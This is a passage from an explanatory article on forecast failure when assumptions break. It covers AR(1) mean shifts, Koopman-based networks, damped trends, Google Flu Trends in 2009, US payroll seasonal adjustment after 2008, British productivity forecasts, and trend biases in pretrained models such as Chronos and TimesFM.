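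A change in the speed of adjustment, φ, biases an old model's forecasts if it also shifts the mean. If φ falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the mean stays at 100, the old model becomes less accurate but not biased. But the original AR(1) can also be written as 20 + 0.8 × the previous value, which gives a mean of 20 / (1 − 0.8) = 100. If φ rises to just 0.82 and the 20 stays fixed, the mean rises to 20 / 0.18 ≈ 111. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, call this an induced shift and show that it also leads to forecast failure. A small change in how quickly a series adjusts can therefore harm forecasts as much as a large and obvious change in its level.

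Misspecification can still do harm. For example, the false cycle in forecasts of a random walk makes them less accurate, even though it causes no average bias. But in stationary data, misspecification alone does not cause a sudden deterioration with errors of one sign. Clements and Hendry add that the most harmful shifts are also the easiest to detect afterwards. This helps only if someone examines the signs of the errors.

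### Linear updates inside neural networks

Several recent forecasting networks contain a learned component similar to an AR(1). They use Bernard Koopman's 1931 idea that a complicated system can have simple, linear dynamics if it is described with the right set of measurements. The network's encoder turns recent data into a list of numbers called the state, z. The model then multiplies z by the same learned matrix K at each step, so the state after h steps is Kʰz. A decoder turns each resulting state into forecast values.

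If the state is a single number, K is a single number too. A K of 1.1 makes the state grow exponentially, a K of 1 keeps it constant, and a K of 0.8 makes it fade as in the AR(1). With two numbers, K can also rotate the state, which produces a wave. A straight-line trend needs a level and a slope:

new level = level + slope
new slope = slope

From a level of 100 and a slope of 2, repeated updates give 102, 104, 106 and so on.

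The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any state. If the norm of K is at most 1, no update can lengthen the state, so Kʰz is never longer than z. This rules out exponential growth and lasting linear trends, because both eventually exceed any fixed bound. The level-and-slope matrix above has a norm of about 1.62, and no change of units or coordinates can bring it down to 1.

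Each eigenvalue of K is a number, possibly complex, that describes what K does to one component of the state. Its magnitude is the factor by which the component grows or shrinks at each step, and its angle sets the period of any wave. A component whose eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1, on the "unit circle", can persist forever as a constant or a wave. If all eigenvalues lie strictly inside the circle, every component fades and the state approaches zero. If a fixed, continuous decoder receives this state directly, its forecasts settle at a constant.

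Both limits concern the long run, but a forecast covers a finite number of steps. Without a limit on the transition matrix's norm, the state can grow for a while even when all the matrix's eigenvalues are inside the unit circle. Suppose two numbers each shrink by 10% a step, and the previous value of the second is also added to the first. Starting from 0 and 1, the first number rises to 3.9 after nine steps before it fades, so a nine-step forecast would show only the rise.

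### The spectra of KoPE and SKOLR

*Koopman Generative Operators for Efficient Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting* (Marshanski, Nochumsohn and colleagues, 2026) builds such an update into a network called KGO. Its component KoPE works with blocks of values, 24 at a time in the spectral analysis. The model enforces the bound described above by dividing K by its norm whenever the norm exceeds 1.

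In all 36 combinations of dataset and horizon examined, the largest eigenvalue had a magnitude below 1, ranging from 0.59 to 0.96. Averaged over horizons, the magnitude ranged from 0.74 for weather data to 0.87 for two sets of transformer readings. The norm limit guarantees only that no eigenvalue has a magnitude above 1. Every eigenvalue started on the unit circle, so they all moved inside it during training.

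A forecast of 720 steps covers 30 blocks and applies K up to 29 times. By the last block, a component with an eigenvalue of 0.96 retains 31% of its strength, and one with 0.87 retains less than 2%.

Marshanski and colleagues count this as a benefit, because the state cannot grow without bound over a long forecast. They also found that the largest eigenvalues had angles matching the daily and weekly cycles in several datasets, although nobody had given the model those periods. They found no consistent angle for exchange rates, which have no such cycle.

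The accuracy results follow a similar pattern. Marshanski and colleagues replaced KoPE's sequence of states with an encoding of the last block alone, which raised probabilistic forecast error by an average of 17% across all settings. On exchange rates, though, the version with KoPE was 1% to 4% worse at all four horizons. Each figure comes from a single training run, so this small deficit may be chance, but KoPE doesn't show the advantage there that it shows elsewhere.

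*SKOLR* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar update without a built-in limit on the norm. Its network splits a series into branches that emphasise different frequencies, each with its own matrix. On road-traffic data, all eigenvalues of both branches' matrices lay inside the unit circle, and those of one branch clustered around a magnitude of 0.4. Zhang and colleagues take this as some reassurance that errors will fade during a long forecast instead of accumulating.

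The argument about errors is correct, but the matrix K also shrinks real changes, because it multiplies both the true part of the state and the error. An eigenvalue of 0.4 shrinks its component to 1% of its original size after five updates, whether that component is a mistake in the latest reading or the start of real growth. Fast fading is a reasonable assumption for road occupancy, which cannot rise indefinitely, but it would be less reasonable for the sales of a growing firm.

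The spectra do not settle how the complete networks forecast a trend, because the state passes through other parts before it becomes a forecast:

- Both models rescale each input window and add its recent level back to the forecast, so a fading state does not have to mean a return to a historical mean.
- Both decoders produce a whole block of values at once, and a block can slope upwards.
- Both decoders are nonlinear. A state that shrinks by 10% a step can serve as a clock, since its logarithm falls by the same amount each time, and a decoder can turn that into an approximately straight line over the horizons it was trained on.
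- KoPE's states are also rescaled to a standard size before decoding, which can restore a faded wave to full strength.
- KGO's probabilistic decoder adds a learned offset, which can change the level or slope within a block. By itself it is the same for every block, so a trend across blocks also needs help from the changing state.

KGO's rescaled states stay within fixed bounds, so its average forecast cannot rise without limit, but it can still rise over 720 steps. The matrix has even less influence in SKOLR's main experiments, because each block is a third as long as the forecast and three updates cover the whole horizon.

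SKOLR's results on the M4 collection of 100,000 mostly economic and business series suggest that the other parts matter. On the yearly series, many of which grow, its average percentage error over six years was 13.3%, the lowest of eleven models. This shows that the architecture can forecast such series well over short horizons. It does not show that a fading state produced the growth, because the models trained on M4 are separate from the one whose eigenvalues Zhang and colleagues plotted.

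Zhang and colleagues also took models trained to forecast 48 steps and extended their forecasts to 144 by applying the matrix more times. Their squared errors were 17% to 63% higher than those of versions trained for 144 steps on the same four datasets. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fading, because the 144-step versions also received three times as much history. But it is a reason not to assume that a stable update will stay accurate beyond its training horizon.

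### Letting a trend fade

The damped trend, which Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie introduced in 1985, is a compromise between continuing a trend forever and ignoring it. The method estimates the current level and slope by exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight. It then multiplies the slope by a factor φ below 1 at each future step, so the forecast for h steps ahead is

level + slope × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

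The table uses a level of 100, a slope of 2 and φ = 0.9.

| Forecast | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trend | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100 |
| Damped trend | 101.8 | 107.4 | 111.7 | 118 |
| Undamped trend | 102.0 | 110.0 | 120.0 | No limit |

The damped trend, written as a linear update, has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.9. The slope fades but the level persists, so the forecast never returns to an old mean. A matrix with a norm of 1 can represent this in suitable coordinates, but one whose eigenvalues all lie strictly inside the unit circle can't, unless another part of the model supplies the level.

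Damping helps when nobody knows whether growth will last. Suppose the trend is equally likely to continue unchanged or to stop at once, so the value ten steps ahead will be either 120 or 100. The expected squared error is 200 for both the undamped forecast and the forecast with no trend, but 103 for the damped one. The undamped forecast has a lower expected error than the damped one only if the chance that growth continues exceeds 79%.

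Results from real data are consistent with this. In the M4 competition, whose results Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published in 2020, exponential smoothing had an average percentage error of 13.8% with an undamped trend, 13.1% with no trend and 12.7% with a damped trend. The damped trend's advantage is modest, but it is averaged over 100,000 series, so luck with a few of them cannot explain it.

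An average also includes the series for which damping was wrong. If growth in the example continues, the damped forecast is too low by 0.2 one step ahead, 2.6 at five steps and 8.3 at ten. The smoothing raises the level as new data arrive, so each new forecast starts from about the right place and then flattens too early again. A company that forecasts thousands of products can accept these errors in exchange for better average accuracy, but one that depends on a single steadily growing product would order too little every time.

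## What happened when flu surveillance, job statistics and productivity forecasts relied on such assumptions?

Google's flu estimates, US job statistics and British productivity forecasts all relied on past patterns continuing, and appear to have gone wrong when those patterns changed. Google missed almost the entire first wave of a pandemic, but the error in US employment was probably below 0.1%. British forecasters overestimated productivity for more than a decade, even though they published their errors every year.

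### Google Flu Trends and the 2009 pandemic

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects doctors' reports on the share of patient visits that are for influenza-like illness and publishes the figures one to two weeks later. In November 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated the same share from internet searches with a delay of about a day. It therefore predicted a number that the CDC had not yet published, rather than the future course of an epidemic.

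To build Google Flu Trends, Google's engineers started with the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and kept the 45 that best matched the CDC's figures from 2003 to 2007. A linear model then converted the popularity of those searches into an estimated share of doctor visits (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*).

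The model learned its winter bias from its training data, since no yearly cycle was written into the formula. Flu peaked every winter in those years, so any search that also rose every winter matched it well, whether or not the people searching had flu. The engineers found and removed an extreme example, searches about high-school basketball, which follow a similar calendar.

Less obvious winter searches stayed in the Google Flu Trends model. Cook, Conrad and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, later broke down the model's search volume by topic in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011). Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and their symptoms, accounted for 48% of the volume, while searches about symptoms of flu itself accounted for only 8%.

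Before launch, Google's engineers tested the model by leaving one flu season out of the fitting. The estimates for that season matched the CDC's data about as well as those for the other seasons, which the engineers took as a sign that they had not overfitted the model. But the season they left out was another ordinary winter. Flu and winter had always coincided, so the test could not show whether the model tracked only flu or partly tracked winter.

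They stopped coinciding in April 2009, when a new H1N1 flu virus began to spread in the United States after the usual season had ended. The table gives Olson and colleagues' comparison for that spring. "Excess" is the number of percentage points by which flu-like illness exceeded its expected level each week, summed over the whole wave.

| Area | Peak share of visits, surveillance | Peak share, Google | Excess, surveillance | Excess, Google |
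|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.7% | 1.5% | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 4.9% | 1.4% | 27.2 | 0.6 |
| New York City | 14.3% | 1.4% | 55.5 | 1.3 |

Google's model detected about 3% of the excess illness nationally. The gap for New York City is less clear-cut because it compares the city's emergency departments with Google's estimate for the whole state. The regional and national rows do not have this mismatch, and they show the same failure.

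The estimates from search data looked plausible because from May to August they stayed below the level expected without an epidemic, as they would in a normal summer. Health officials noticed the discrepancy almost immediately, but only because they could compare the estimates with reports from doctors and hospitals.

In September 2009, Google introduced an updated model whose training data also included the first months of the pandemic. It replaced the published history with the new model's estimates, which put the national excess for the spring at 9.7, close to the true 10.3. Anyone who consulted the history afterward would have seen an accurate record of a wave the service had missed at the time.

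Cook and colleagues nevertheless concluded that both versions had performed well before and during the pandemic, although they acknowledged that the original did poorly in the first wave. Their conclusion rests largely on correlation, which was 0.91 for the original model from March to December 2009. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, regardless of their size. If the true shares are 2%, 4% and 6% and the estimates are 1.1%, 1.2% and 1.3%, the correlation is a perfect 1.

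The two teams also got very different correlations for the spring wave. Olson and colleagues report a national R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.91, while Cook and colleagues report a correlation of 0.29, or an R² of only 0.08. Cook's team left out two weeks around the start of May because of the intense media attention, and this probably explains most of the difference. Doctor visits jumped in those weeks, so a brief jump in searches at the same time would be enough to produce a high correlation.

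It is less certain that the season caused the failure. Cook and colleagues suggest that people may use different search terms when they fall ill in summer, but they also found that searches about bronchitis and pneumonia were less common relative to flu than usual throughout the pandemic. The original model's typical error was larger in the second wave, from August to December, than in the first (2.3 percentage points against 0.8). The season therefore cannot fully explain the failure, though it may have contributed, since the second wave peaked in October, well before the usual winter peak. Under either explanation, the model relied on the searches that accompany flu in an ordinary winter, and people searched differently during the pandemic.

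The updated model later failed in the opposite direction. In the 2012/13 season, it put the national excess at 73.2, about 2.7 times the CDC's figure of 27.3. One proposed cause is heavy news coverage, which may have led healthy people to search for flu. Another is a change to Google's search engine, which had begun to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses. The overestimates point to a broader assumption, that a given amount of illness always produces the same amount of searching. They are not evidence that the model was detecting winter instead of flu, because neither proposed cause involves a false seasonal pattern. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance.

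### The winter of 2008–09 in US job statistics

Every month, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reports how many people are on company and government payrolls. The raw number rises and falls with the seasons, partly because shops hire before Christmas and cut staff in January. Statisticians remove this seasonal pattern so that readers can see the underlying change. Wright (2013), in *Unseasonal Seasonals?*, calculates that this correction alters the monthly change in employment by an average of 660,000 jobs, far more than the adjusted figure normally changes in a month. A small percentage error in the correction can therefore matter.

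At the time, the BLS used a program called X-12. In simplified form, it estimates a smooth trend, measures how far each January lies from that trend, and averages these gaps over neighbouring years. The average is January's seasonal effect, which the program removes from the raw figure. It treats the other months the same way. The method lets seasonal patterns change, but only slowly, and it relies on everything else averaging out over the years.

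The worst job losses of the 2008–09 recession came between November 2008 and March 2009, after a financial collapse unrelated to the season. A smooth trend cannot follow such a steep fall exactly, so employment was above the trend just before the fall and below it just after. X-12 counted part of these gaps as seasonal. Its estimates of seasonal effects became too high for the second half of the year and too low for the first, so removing those effects in later years made adjusted employment too low in the second half and too high in the first.

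A simplified calculation shows how long one bad winter affects the figures. Suppose the recession puts January 2009 employment 0.5% below trend, or 650,000 jobs out of 130 million. A common setting of the program averages seven Januaries, with weights of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 3/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15. A longer setting averages eleven, with no weight above 1/9. The table shows how much of the 650,000-job shortfall each setting counts as seasonal.

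| January | Seven-year average | Eleven-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 130,000 | 72,000 |
| 2010 | 130,000 | 72,000 |
| 2011 | 87,000 | 72,000 |
| 2012 | 43,000 | 72,000 |
| 2013 | 0 | 48,000 |
| 2014 | 0 | 24,000 |

With the seven-year average, the adjusted figure for January 2010 would be 130,000 jobs too high, although nothing unusual happened that month.

Wright estimated the real distortion by building an alternative history in which the recession had no seasonal timing. For each month from July 2008 to May 2009, Wright multiplied all 152 industry series that make up total payrolls by a single factor. The eleven factors were chosen so that seasonally adjusted total employment fell steadily, by about 550,000 jobs a month. Wright then seasonally adjusted the altered data in the usual way and compared the results for later years with those from the real data.

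The distortion peaked at slightly more than 100,000 jobs in late 2009 and early 2010, then shrank over the following years. The calculation assumes that the true seasonal pattern did not change that winter. Wright also tried treating all the data for 2008 and 2009 as missing, which gave a similar figure of about 100,000 for 2010.

An error of 100,000 jobs is tiny compared with a total of 130 million, but investors and officials watch the monthly change. If the reported level goes from 100,000 too low to 100,000 too high within six months, reported growth is overstated by more than 30,000 jobs a month. From 2010 to 2013, the economy seemed to strengthen every spring and weaken every summer. Wright attributes part of the pattern in the first three years to the distortion, but very little of the pattern in 2013.

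The program had two checks that might have given a warning. One automatically screens for outliers, but Wright notes that it handles only those that affect a single month, and the job losses lasted five months. The other estimates the seasonal effects from several overlapping stretches of data and flags a series if the estimates differ by more than 3%. It flagged 25 of the 152 series but did not identify the recession as the cause. A 3% threshold is also very coarse for this purpose, since the distortion in total employment was less than 0.1%.

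Wall Street analysts warned of a problem with the jobs figures after they had trouble forecasting them. They could not confirm their suspicion by waiting for the true number, because seasonally adjusted employment can only be estimated. This makes an error harder to detect than Google's was, and experts still disagree about whether there was a significant one.

Jurgen Kropf and Nicole Hudson of the BLS concluded in 2012 that the recession had no material effect on the seasonal adjustment. They added a gradual decline, or ramp, to the model for each industry so that the program would not mistake the recession for a seasonal change. On average, their ramps ran from October 2007 to May 2010. Wright objects that such long ramps don't address the concern, which is about the five months when the losses were concentrated. The objection is reasonable, since a slow decline over 31 months can leave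 most of a sudden winter drop unexplained.

*Seasonal Adjustment and the Great Recession* (Tiller and Evans, 2014), also from the BLS, tested the program on artificial series. Each fell from 100 to 95 with no seasonal pattern, so any seasonal effect in the output had to be an error. Tiller and Evans switched off the program's outlier detection and forecasting to see how the basic averages performed on their own.

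- When the series fell in a straight line over twelve months, the program found no seasonal effect.
- When the fall accelerated over twelve months and then stopped abruptly, it found very small ones.
- When the whole fall came in one month, it produced a clear false pattern that extended three years in each direction. The adjusted series seemed to recover every winter and relapse every spring.

Tiller and Evans concluded that the method is "reasonably robust" to recessions. They also expected standard outlier detection to find a sudden one-month drop and remove its influence.

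Their tests are good evidence against a large distortion, especially as the accelerating fall ended more abruptly than the real one, but they are less conclusive about a small distortion. An error of 100,000 jobs is about 0.08% of employment, which many people would call very small. Wright's estimate and Tiller and Evans's conclusion may therefore both be correct, and part of the disagreement is about how much accuracy users of job statistics need.

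Wright proposed constraining the seasonal effects more tightly, so that they vary less from year to year. This strengthens the assumption that seasonal patterns are stable, which makes sense because the program had produced a false seasonal pattern by treating a single winter too readily as a lasting change. But a longer average, which constrains the effects more tightly, also prolongs the error, even though it roughly halves it at first in the table above. Tiller and Evans found the same in their tests, where a longer average reduced the distortion for two years, increased it in the third and extended it for two more.

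A tighter constraint also makes the method slower to respond to real changes. As Americans did more of their Christmas shopping online, courier companies hired more people every December. Wright shows that the existing method was already too slow to treat this hiring as seasonal, so the adjusted figures for couriers showed a burst of hiring each December and job losses in the new year. With a tighter constraint, the method would take even longer to adapt. Wright prefers the tighter constraint mainly because the resulting estimates are more useful for forecasting, not because it suits every industry.

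The COVID-19 pandemic posed the same problem on a much larger scale. US payrolls fell by about 20 million in April 2020, a drop clearly too large to be seasonal. In March, Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, had advised national agencies to treat the affected months as outliers from the start, so that they would not alter the seasonal pattern, and to decide later whether the change was temporary or lasting.

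The pandemic also exposed the assumption that seasonal effects grow in proportion to the figures being adjusted. Suppose 200,000 people normally claim unemployment benefits in a certain week, 20% below the year's weekly average of 250,000. A proportional adjustment divides the raw figure by 0.8, which adds 50,000 claims in a normal year but 200,000 if claims jump to 800,000. A fixed adjustment would add 50,000 in both cases. The US Department of Labor switched from proportional to fixed adjustments for its weekly claims figures in September 2020, about six months after claims surged.

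### Forecasts of a recovery in British productivity

Labour productivity is the amount an economy produces per hour of work. Its growth largely determines how fast wages and tax revenue can rise over the long run. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the UK government's official economic forecasts since 2010, so its productivity forecasts influence how much the government plans to tax and spend.

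For most of that time, the OBR forecast that productivity growth would recover towards its rate before the 2008 financial crisis, but growth did not recover. According to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), growth averaged 2.1% a year from 1998 to 2007, 0.6% from 2010 to 2019 and 0.4% from 2020 to 2024. The table compares three of the OBR's assumptions about underlying growth with actual growth in the preceding years.

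| Forecast | Growth assumed | Recent average growth |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | 1.8% in 2021 | 0.2% (previous five years) |
| March 2025 | 1.3% in 2029 | 0.4% (2020–2024) |
| November 2025 | 1.0% in 2030 | 0.4% (2020–2024) |

Errors in growth rates accumulate, so a forecaster who assumes that output per hour grows 1.8% a year when the true rate is 0.4% will overestimate its level by 7% after five years.

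In its *Forecast evaluation report 2017*, the OBR explains why it kept forecasting a recovery in productivity growth. It had believed that the weakness came from temporary, if persistent, causes, and that growth would return to its long-run average as they faded. At first, it thought the cause was probably that firms had kept more staff than they needed during the recession, but this became less convincing once firms started hiring again. The OBR then put more weight on damaged banks, which were failing to move money to more productive businesses, but productivity stayed weak even after the banks recovered. Later, it expected low unemployment to push up wages and give firms a reason to use labour more efficiently, but this had not happened either.

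Each explanation was reasonable when the OBR adopted it. But whenever one became less convincing, the OBR found a new reason to keep forecasting a recovery. Productivity did grow by 1.5% in 2016, which the report describes as "yet another false dawn" because growth weakened again in 2017.

In November 2017, the OBR cut its assumption about medium-term productivity growth by 0.5 percentage points. By March 2025 the assumption was 1.3%, about halfway between the averages before and after the financial crisis. In its *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity*, published that month, the OBR acknowledged that its successive forecasts had been too optimistic. It cut the assumption to 1.0% in November 2025.

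The OBR explains the later cut by saying that so many years of weakness make a rapid rebound unlikely. It now attributes more of the slowdown to lasting causes, such as stagnating trade, the decline of once fast-growing sectors and an ageing population that needs more care workers. The timing of the cut was less obvious than this suggests. Christensen and Thwaites (2025), in *Trend setters*, pointed out a month before the cut that the latest data contained, if anything, some good news about productivity. The OBR replied in effect that even the more favourable measures showed growth no stronger than in the 2010s.

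The November 2025 forecast still contains a recovery, though a smaller one. Underlying productivity growth rises from 0.7% in 2025 to 1.0% in 2030, as the effects of past shocks fade and artificial intelligence adds an estimated 0.2 percentage points. In this central forecast, the government has a surplus of £22 billion on its day-to-day budget in 2029–30. If productivity growth reached 1.5% instead, the surplus would be £59 billion.

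Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026) argue in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR* that the OBR's forecasts repeatedly turn upwards towards an outdated trend, just as those of a simple autoregression do after an unnoticed location shift. They compared the OBR's record with a smoothed random walk, which uses the previous two years of data and has no earlier trend to return to. On data up to early 2020, the random walk was clearly more accurate at horizons beyond about five quarters. On data up to 2025, the two were similarly accurate up to about ten quarters, and the random walk's advantage grew at longer horizons.

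This shows that a simple alternative would have worked better, but only for a single series in which growth stayed low for the whole period, so any method that extrapolated recent growth would have done well. If productivity had rebounded in 2013, as it had after earlier recessions, the random walk would have lagged behind and the OBR's forecasts would have looked more accurate. The comparison is also retrospective, although Castle and colleagues used only the data available at each forecast date.

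The errors also probably came from the forecasters' judgement rather than from the model in the strict sense. The OBR uses a large set of equations, but its committee decides what to assume about long-run productivity and takes full responsibility for that judgement. *The Missing Link*, from the British economic research institute NIESR, notes that most other forecasters were too optimistic as well. It attributes the errors largely to an expectation that growth would return to its average, without enough analysis of why productivity was changing. Replacing the software would not have helped if the same people had then entered the same assumption. The case shows that an assumption can be built into forecasters' judgement as well as into a formula, and that forecasters can keep it for years when they have a plausible explanation based on temporary causes.

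Routine checks exposed the failure, so it was not silent either. The law requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its forecasts at least once a year, and its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) states that one purpose is to find persistent bias. The 2017 edition called the productivity shortfall a recurring theme of earlier reports. Their readers could see that the errors had the same sign year after year.

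Yet the checks took a long time to change the forecast, partly because a five-year forecast can't be fully tested until five years have passed. By October 2017, the OBR had made 16 forecasts but could compare only five of them with outcomes five years ahead. Those five covered overlapping periods, so one long slump could account for all of their errors.

Another reason is that the OBR's overall record looked respectable. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), its former chair Richard Hughes said that its forecasts had been more accurate than the Treasury's earlier ones over the first three years of the horizon. They were further off in the fourth and fifth years, and Hughes attributed the economic part of this to overestimated productivity. He also pointed out that the OBR had faced larger shocks than the Treasury had. The larger shocks are a fair defence of the OBR's overall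 accuracy, but they do not explain why its productivity errors were so consistently in one direction.

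## Do large pretrained forecasting models carry the same assumptions?

Large pretrained models carry some of the same assumptions. These come mostly from training and design choices, not from a formula, and they differ between models. The models continue regular cycles very well. Several flatten steep growth, and some forecast a fall after a series has levelled off. A permanent shift in level seems to cause less trouble, because the models rescale each series before they forecast it. Some apparent biases are not errors, since the best forecast of noisy data is often nearly flat.

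### From a series to a forecast

*Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) adapts a language model to forecasting. The model, also called Chronos, works in five steps, shown here on the eight quarters of ice-cream sales from the first section.

1. It divides every value by the average absolute value in the history, here 31.25. The latest value, 30, becomes 0.96.
2. It rounds each scaled value to one of 4,094 evenly spaced levels between −15 and 15. Each level is a token, the equivalent of a word. Neighbouring tokens are about 230 litres apart.
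3. A neural network reads the tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token.
4. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until it reaches the horizon. Many such runs give a range of possible futures, whose median can serve as a single forecast.
5. It multiplies the results by 31.25 to return to thousands of litres.

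Chronos receives no dates or sampling frequency, so it has no built-in cycle length. It learns how to handle a yearly cycle from its training data, which combine real and artificial series. The artificial series mix straight-line trends, smooth variation and cycles of common calendar lengths.

Many other models read a series in patches, which are blocks of consecutive values, instead of one value at a time. Chronos-Bolt, a later and faster version of Chronos, uses patches of 16 values. TimesFM-3, a 330-million-parameter model that Google released in August 2026, uses patches of 32 and forecasts in blocks of 64. For each future step, it gives nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and uses the median as its point forecast.

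### What rescaling does to shifts and growth

Many models also subtract the input window's average before dividing by a measure of its spread, then reverse both steps on the forecast. The windows 98, 101, 99, 102 and 198, 201, 199, 202 therefore become identical inputs to the network, and the two final forecasts differ by exactly 100. The AR(1) model described earlier kept returning to 100 because that mean was a fixed parameter. A model that rescales each window has no such parameter, so the old level stops affecting its forecasts once the window contains only values from after a location shift.

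A shift is harder to handle when it falls inside the window. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) used generated series whose level jumps from about 100 to about 120, 70% of the way through the history. The average of that window is about 106, so the network has to infer the current level from the pattern. TimesFM-3 was slightly more accurate than the classical methods on these series.

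Rescaling helps less when a series grows. If a series grows by 5% a step for 200 steps, its latest value is 9.5 times its average. Chronos cannot forecast anything above 15 times the average, so continued growth would reach that limit after nine more steps. The early history also loses detail. The series grows more than a hundredfold over the first 100 steps, but after scaling, Chronos represents all those values with about ten of its 4,094 tokens.

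The ceiling is much further above the latest value when a series grows in a straight line. If the line starts at zero, its average is half its latest value, so the ceiling is 7.5 times the latest value. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the limited range makes it theoretically infeasible for Chronos to forecast strong trends. They suggest taking logarithms of the data first, which turns steady percentage growth into a straight line.

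Dividing by the average also leaves few tokens to represent a series that varies little around a high level. For a wave that swings between 49 and 51, neighbouring tokens are 0.37 apart, so only five or six of them cover the swing.

### How much of a trend survives

Ansari and colleagues themselves noticed the weakness on trends. Chronos forecast a straight line accurately but an exponential curve poorly, and they thought this might be because the training data had too few exponential series. It also underestimated trends when the history was short. Its median forecast for a well-known series of airline passenger numbers levelled off when it was given 120 months of data, but followed the trend more closely when it was given 144.

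*Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (Cherif, 2026) measured the effect on artificial series made of a trend, a fixed seasonal pattern and noise. Each method forecast 24 steps. The table shows the slope of the forecast divided by the slope of the true continuation, so 1 is correct and 0 is a flat line. Theta is a classical method that extends only part of a trend.

| Method | Linear trend | Trend that levels off | Exponential trend |
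|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing with a trend | 1.02 | 1.34 | 0.98 |
| Theta | 0.66 | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| Chronos-Bolt-small | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

On a linear trend, Chronos-Bolt's forecast was much like the damped trend in the section on stability, with a damping factor of about 0.98. Theta flattened the line even more, so this tendency is not unique to pretrained models. Chronos-Bolt stands out on the exponential trend. Its forecast also rose only half as fast as a trend that was already levelling off, so correctly predicting a slowdown doesn't fully explain the flattening.

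Extrapolating a trend cautiously can still be an advantage on real data. Cherif compared six methods on 36 series from 19 public datasets, with eight forecast dates per series, for a total of 1,728 forecasts. The next table gives the average MASE for the half of the series with weaker trends and the half with stronger trends.

| Method | Weaker trends | Stronger trends |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt-small | 0.98 | 1.39 |
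| Chronos-T5-small (original design) | 1.05 | 1.46 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.13 | 1.74 |
| Theta | 1.18 | 1.49 |
| Exponential smoothing with a trend | 1.67 | 1.64 |
| Average past slope, extended | 2.27 | 2.05 |

Chronos-Bolt beat exponential smoothing on 78% of the series with weaker trends but only 44% of the others. Its advantage was statistically significant only in the first group. Cherif concludes that the model wins by extending trends less, which reduces its error when a trend doesn't last.

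The synthetic test supports this reading, but the split of the real data is crude. The measure of trend strength compares the smooth part of a series with the irregular remainder, so it counts any slow movement as a trend. Exchange rates, sunspots and heart rates all fall in the "stronger" group, though none of them grows steadily. The series with the clearest lasting growth are a better test. On monthly milk production, exponential smoothing had an error of 0.46 against 0.74 for Chronos-Bolt, while on the airline series the two did equally well.

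Cherif recommends a classical method when the trend is strong and clear. But when Cherif tested an automatic rule of this kind on datasets that weren't used to build it, the rule did no better than always using Chronos. A good reason to expect growth to continue, such as signed contracts, is a better basis for overriding the model than a high trend-strength score.

### When a flat forecast is correct

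In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) used a more controlled design. They changed one property of an artificial series at a time and kept the random noise identical, so any change in the forecast had to come from that property. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 each received 200 values and forecast the next 200, with 50 different draws of the noise.

| Artificial series | Property changed | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-2.5 |
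|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | Average change per step | Continued the observed drift | Continued a smaller drift |
| AR(1) | Dependence on the last value | Nearly flat | Nearly flat |
| Sine wave | Wavelength, 5 to 100 steps | Correct throughout | Correct throughout |
| Zigzag with slopes of +1 and −1 | Steps between reversals | Lost the pattern from 50 steps | Lost it from 25 steps |
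| Build-up followed by a reset | Height that triggers the reset | Kept the pattern | Lost it at high thresholds |
| Random walk with persistent or reversing steps | Degree of persistence | Too smooth | Too smooth |

Jander and colleagues interpret the flat AR(1) forecasts as a bias towards too much persistence, because each forecast value closely resembled the one before. They advise against using either model on such data. However, a correct forecast of an AR(1) is also nearly flat once it has returned to the mean, because it leaves out the unpredictable noise, and any smooth line has high persistence by this measure. The same objection applies to the last row of the table.

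Accuracy is a fairer test. Ansari and colleagues compared squared errors on autoregressive series and found that the original Chronos was less accurate than a fitted autoregression on the two simplest types. On the most complex type, it was as accurate as a fitted autoregression with the correct structure.

Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, found nearly flat forecasts of hourly returns on 1,000 US shares and traced them partly to low predictability. If the available information explains 1% of the variance of returns, the best forecasts have 1% of that variance, or a tenth of the standard deviation, and would look almost flat on a chart of actual returns. But Wan and colleagues also found that the forecasts ranked the shares poorly, which is a real weakness. Training that scores each series separately does little to teach a model which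 shares will do better than others.

The result on drift also depends on what one expects of a forecast. Jander and colleagues prefer Chronos-2 here because it preserves the drift in its input. But with noise of 1 per step, the average change over 200 values has a standard error of 0.07, which is larger than the true drift of at most 0.05. Most of the observed drift was therefore due to chance. Even at the largest true drift, the best fixed share of the observed drift to keep in the forecast would be about a third. TimesFM-2.5 forecast a smaller drift and may well have been more accurate.

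The zigzag is better evidence of a failure because it contained almost no noise. When it reversed every 50 steps, a full cycle took 100 steps, so the input contained two cycles. Both models continued a sine wave of the same length well, so the small number of cycles cannot fully explain the failure. The longest interval between reversals, 100 steps, is a less reasonable test because the input then contained only one reversal.

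Jander and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few patterns other than trends and cycles. This is plausible for Chronos-2 but fits TimesFM less well, because TimesFM's developers report training it on artificial series with piecewise linear trends, and a zigzag is a piecewise linear trend.

### A small worst case and a false decline

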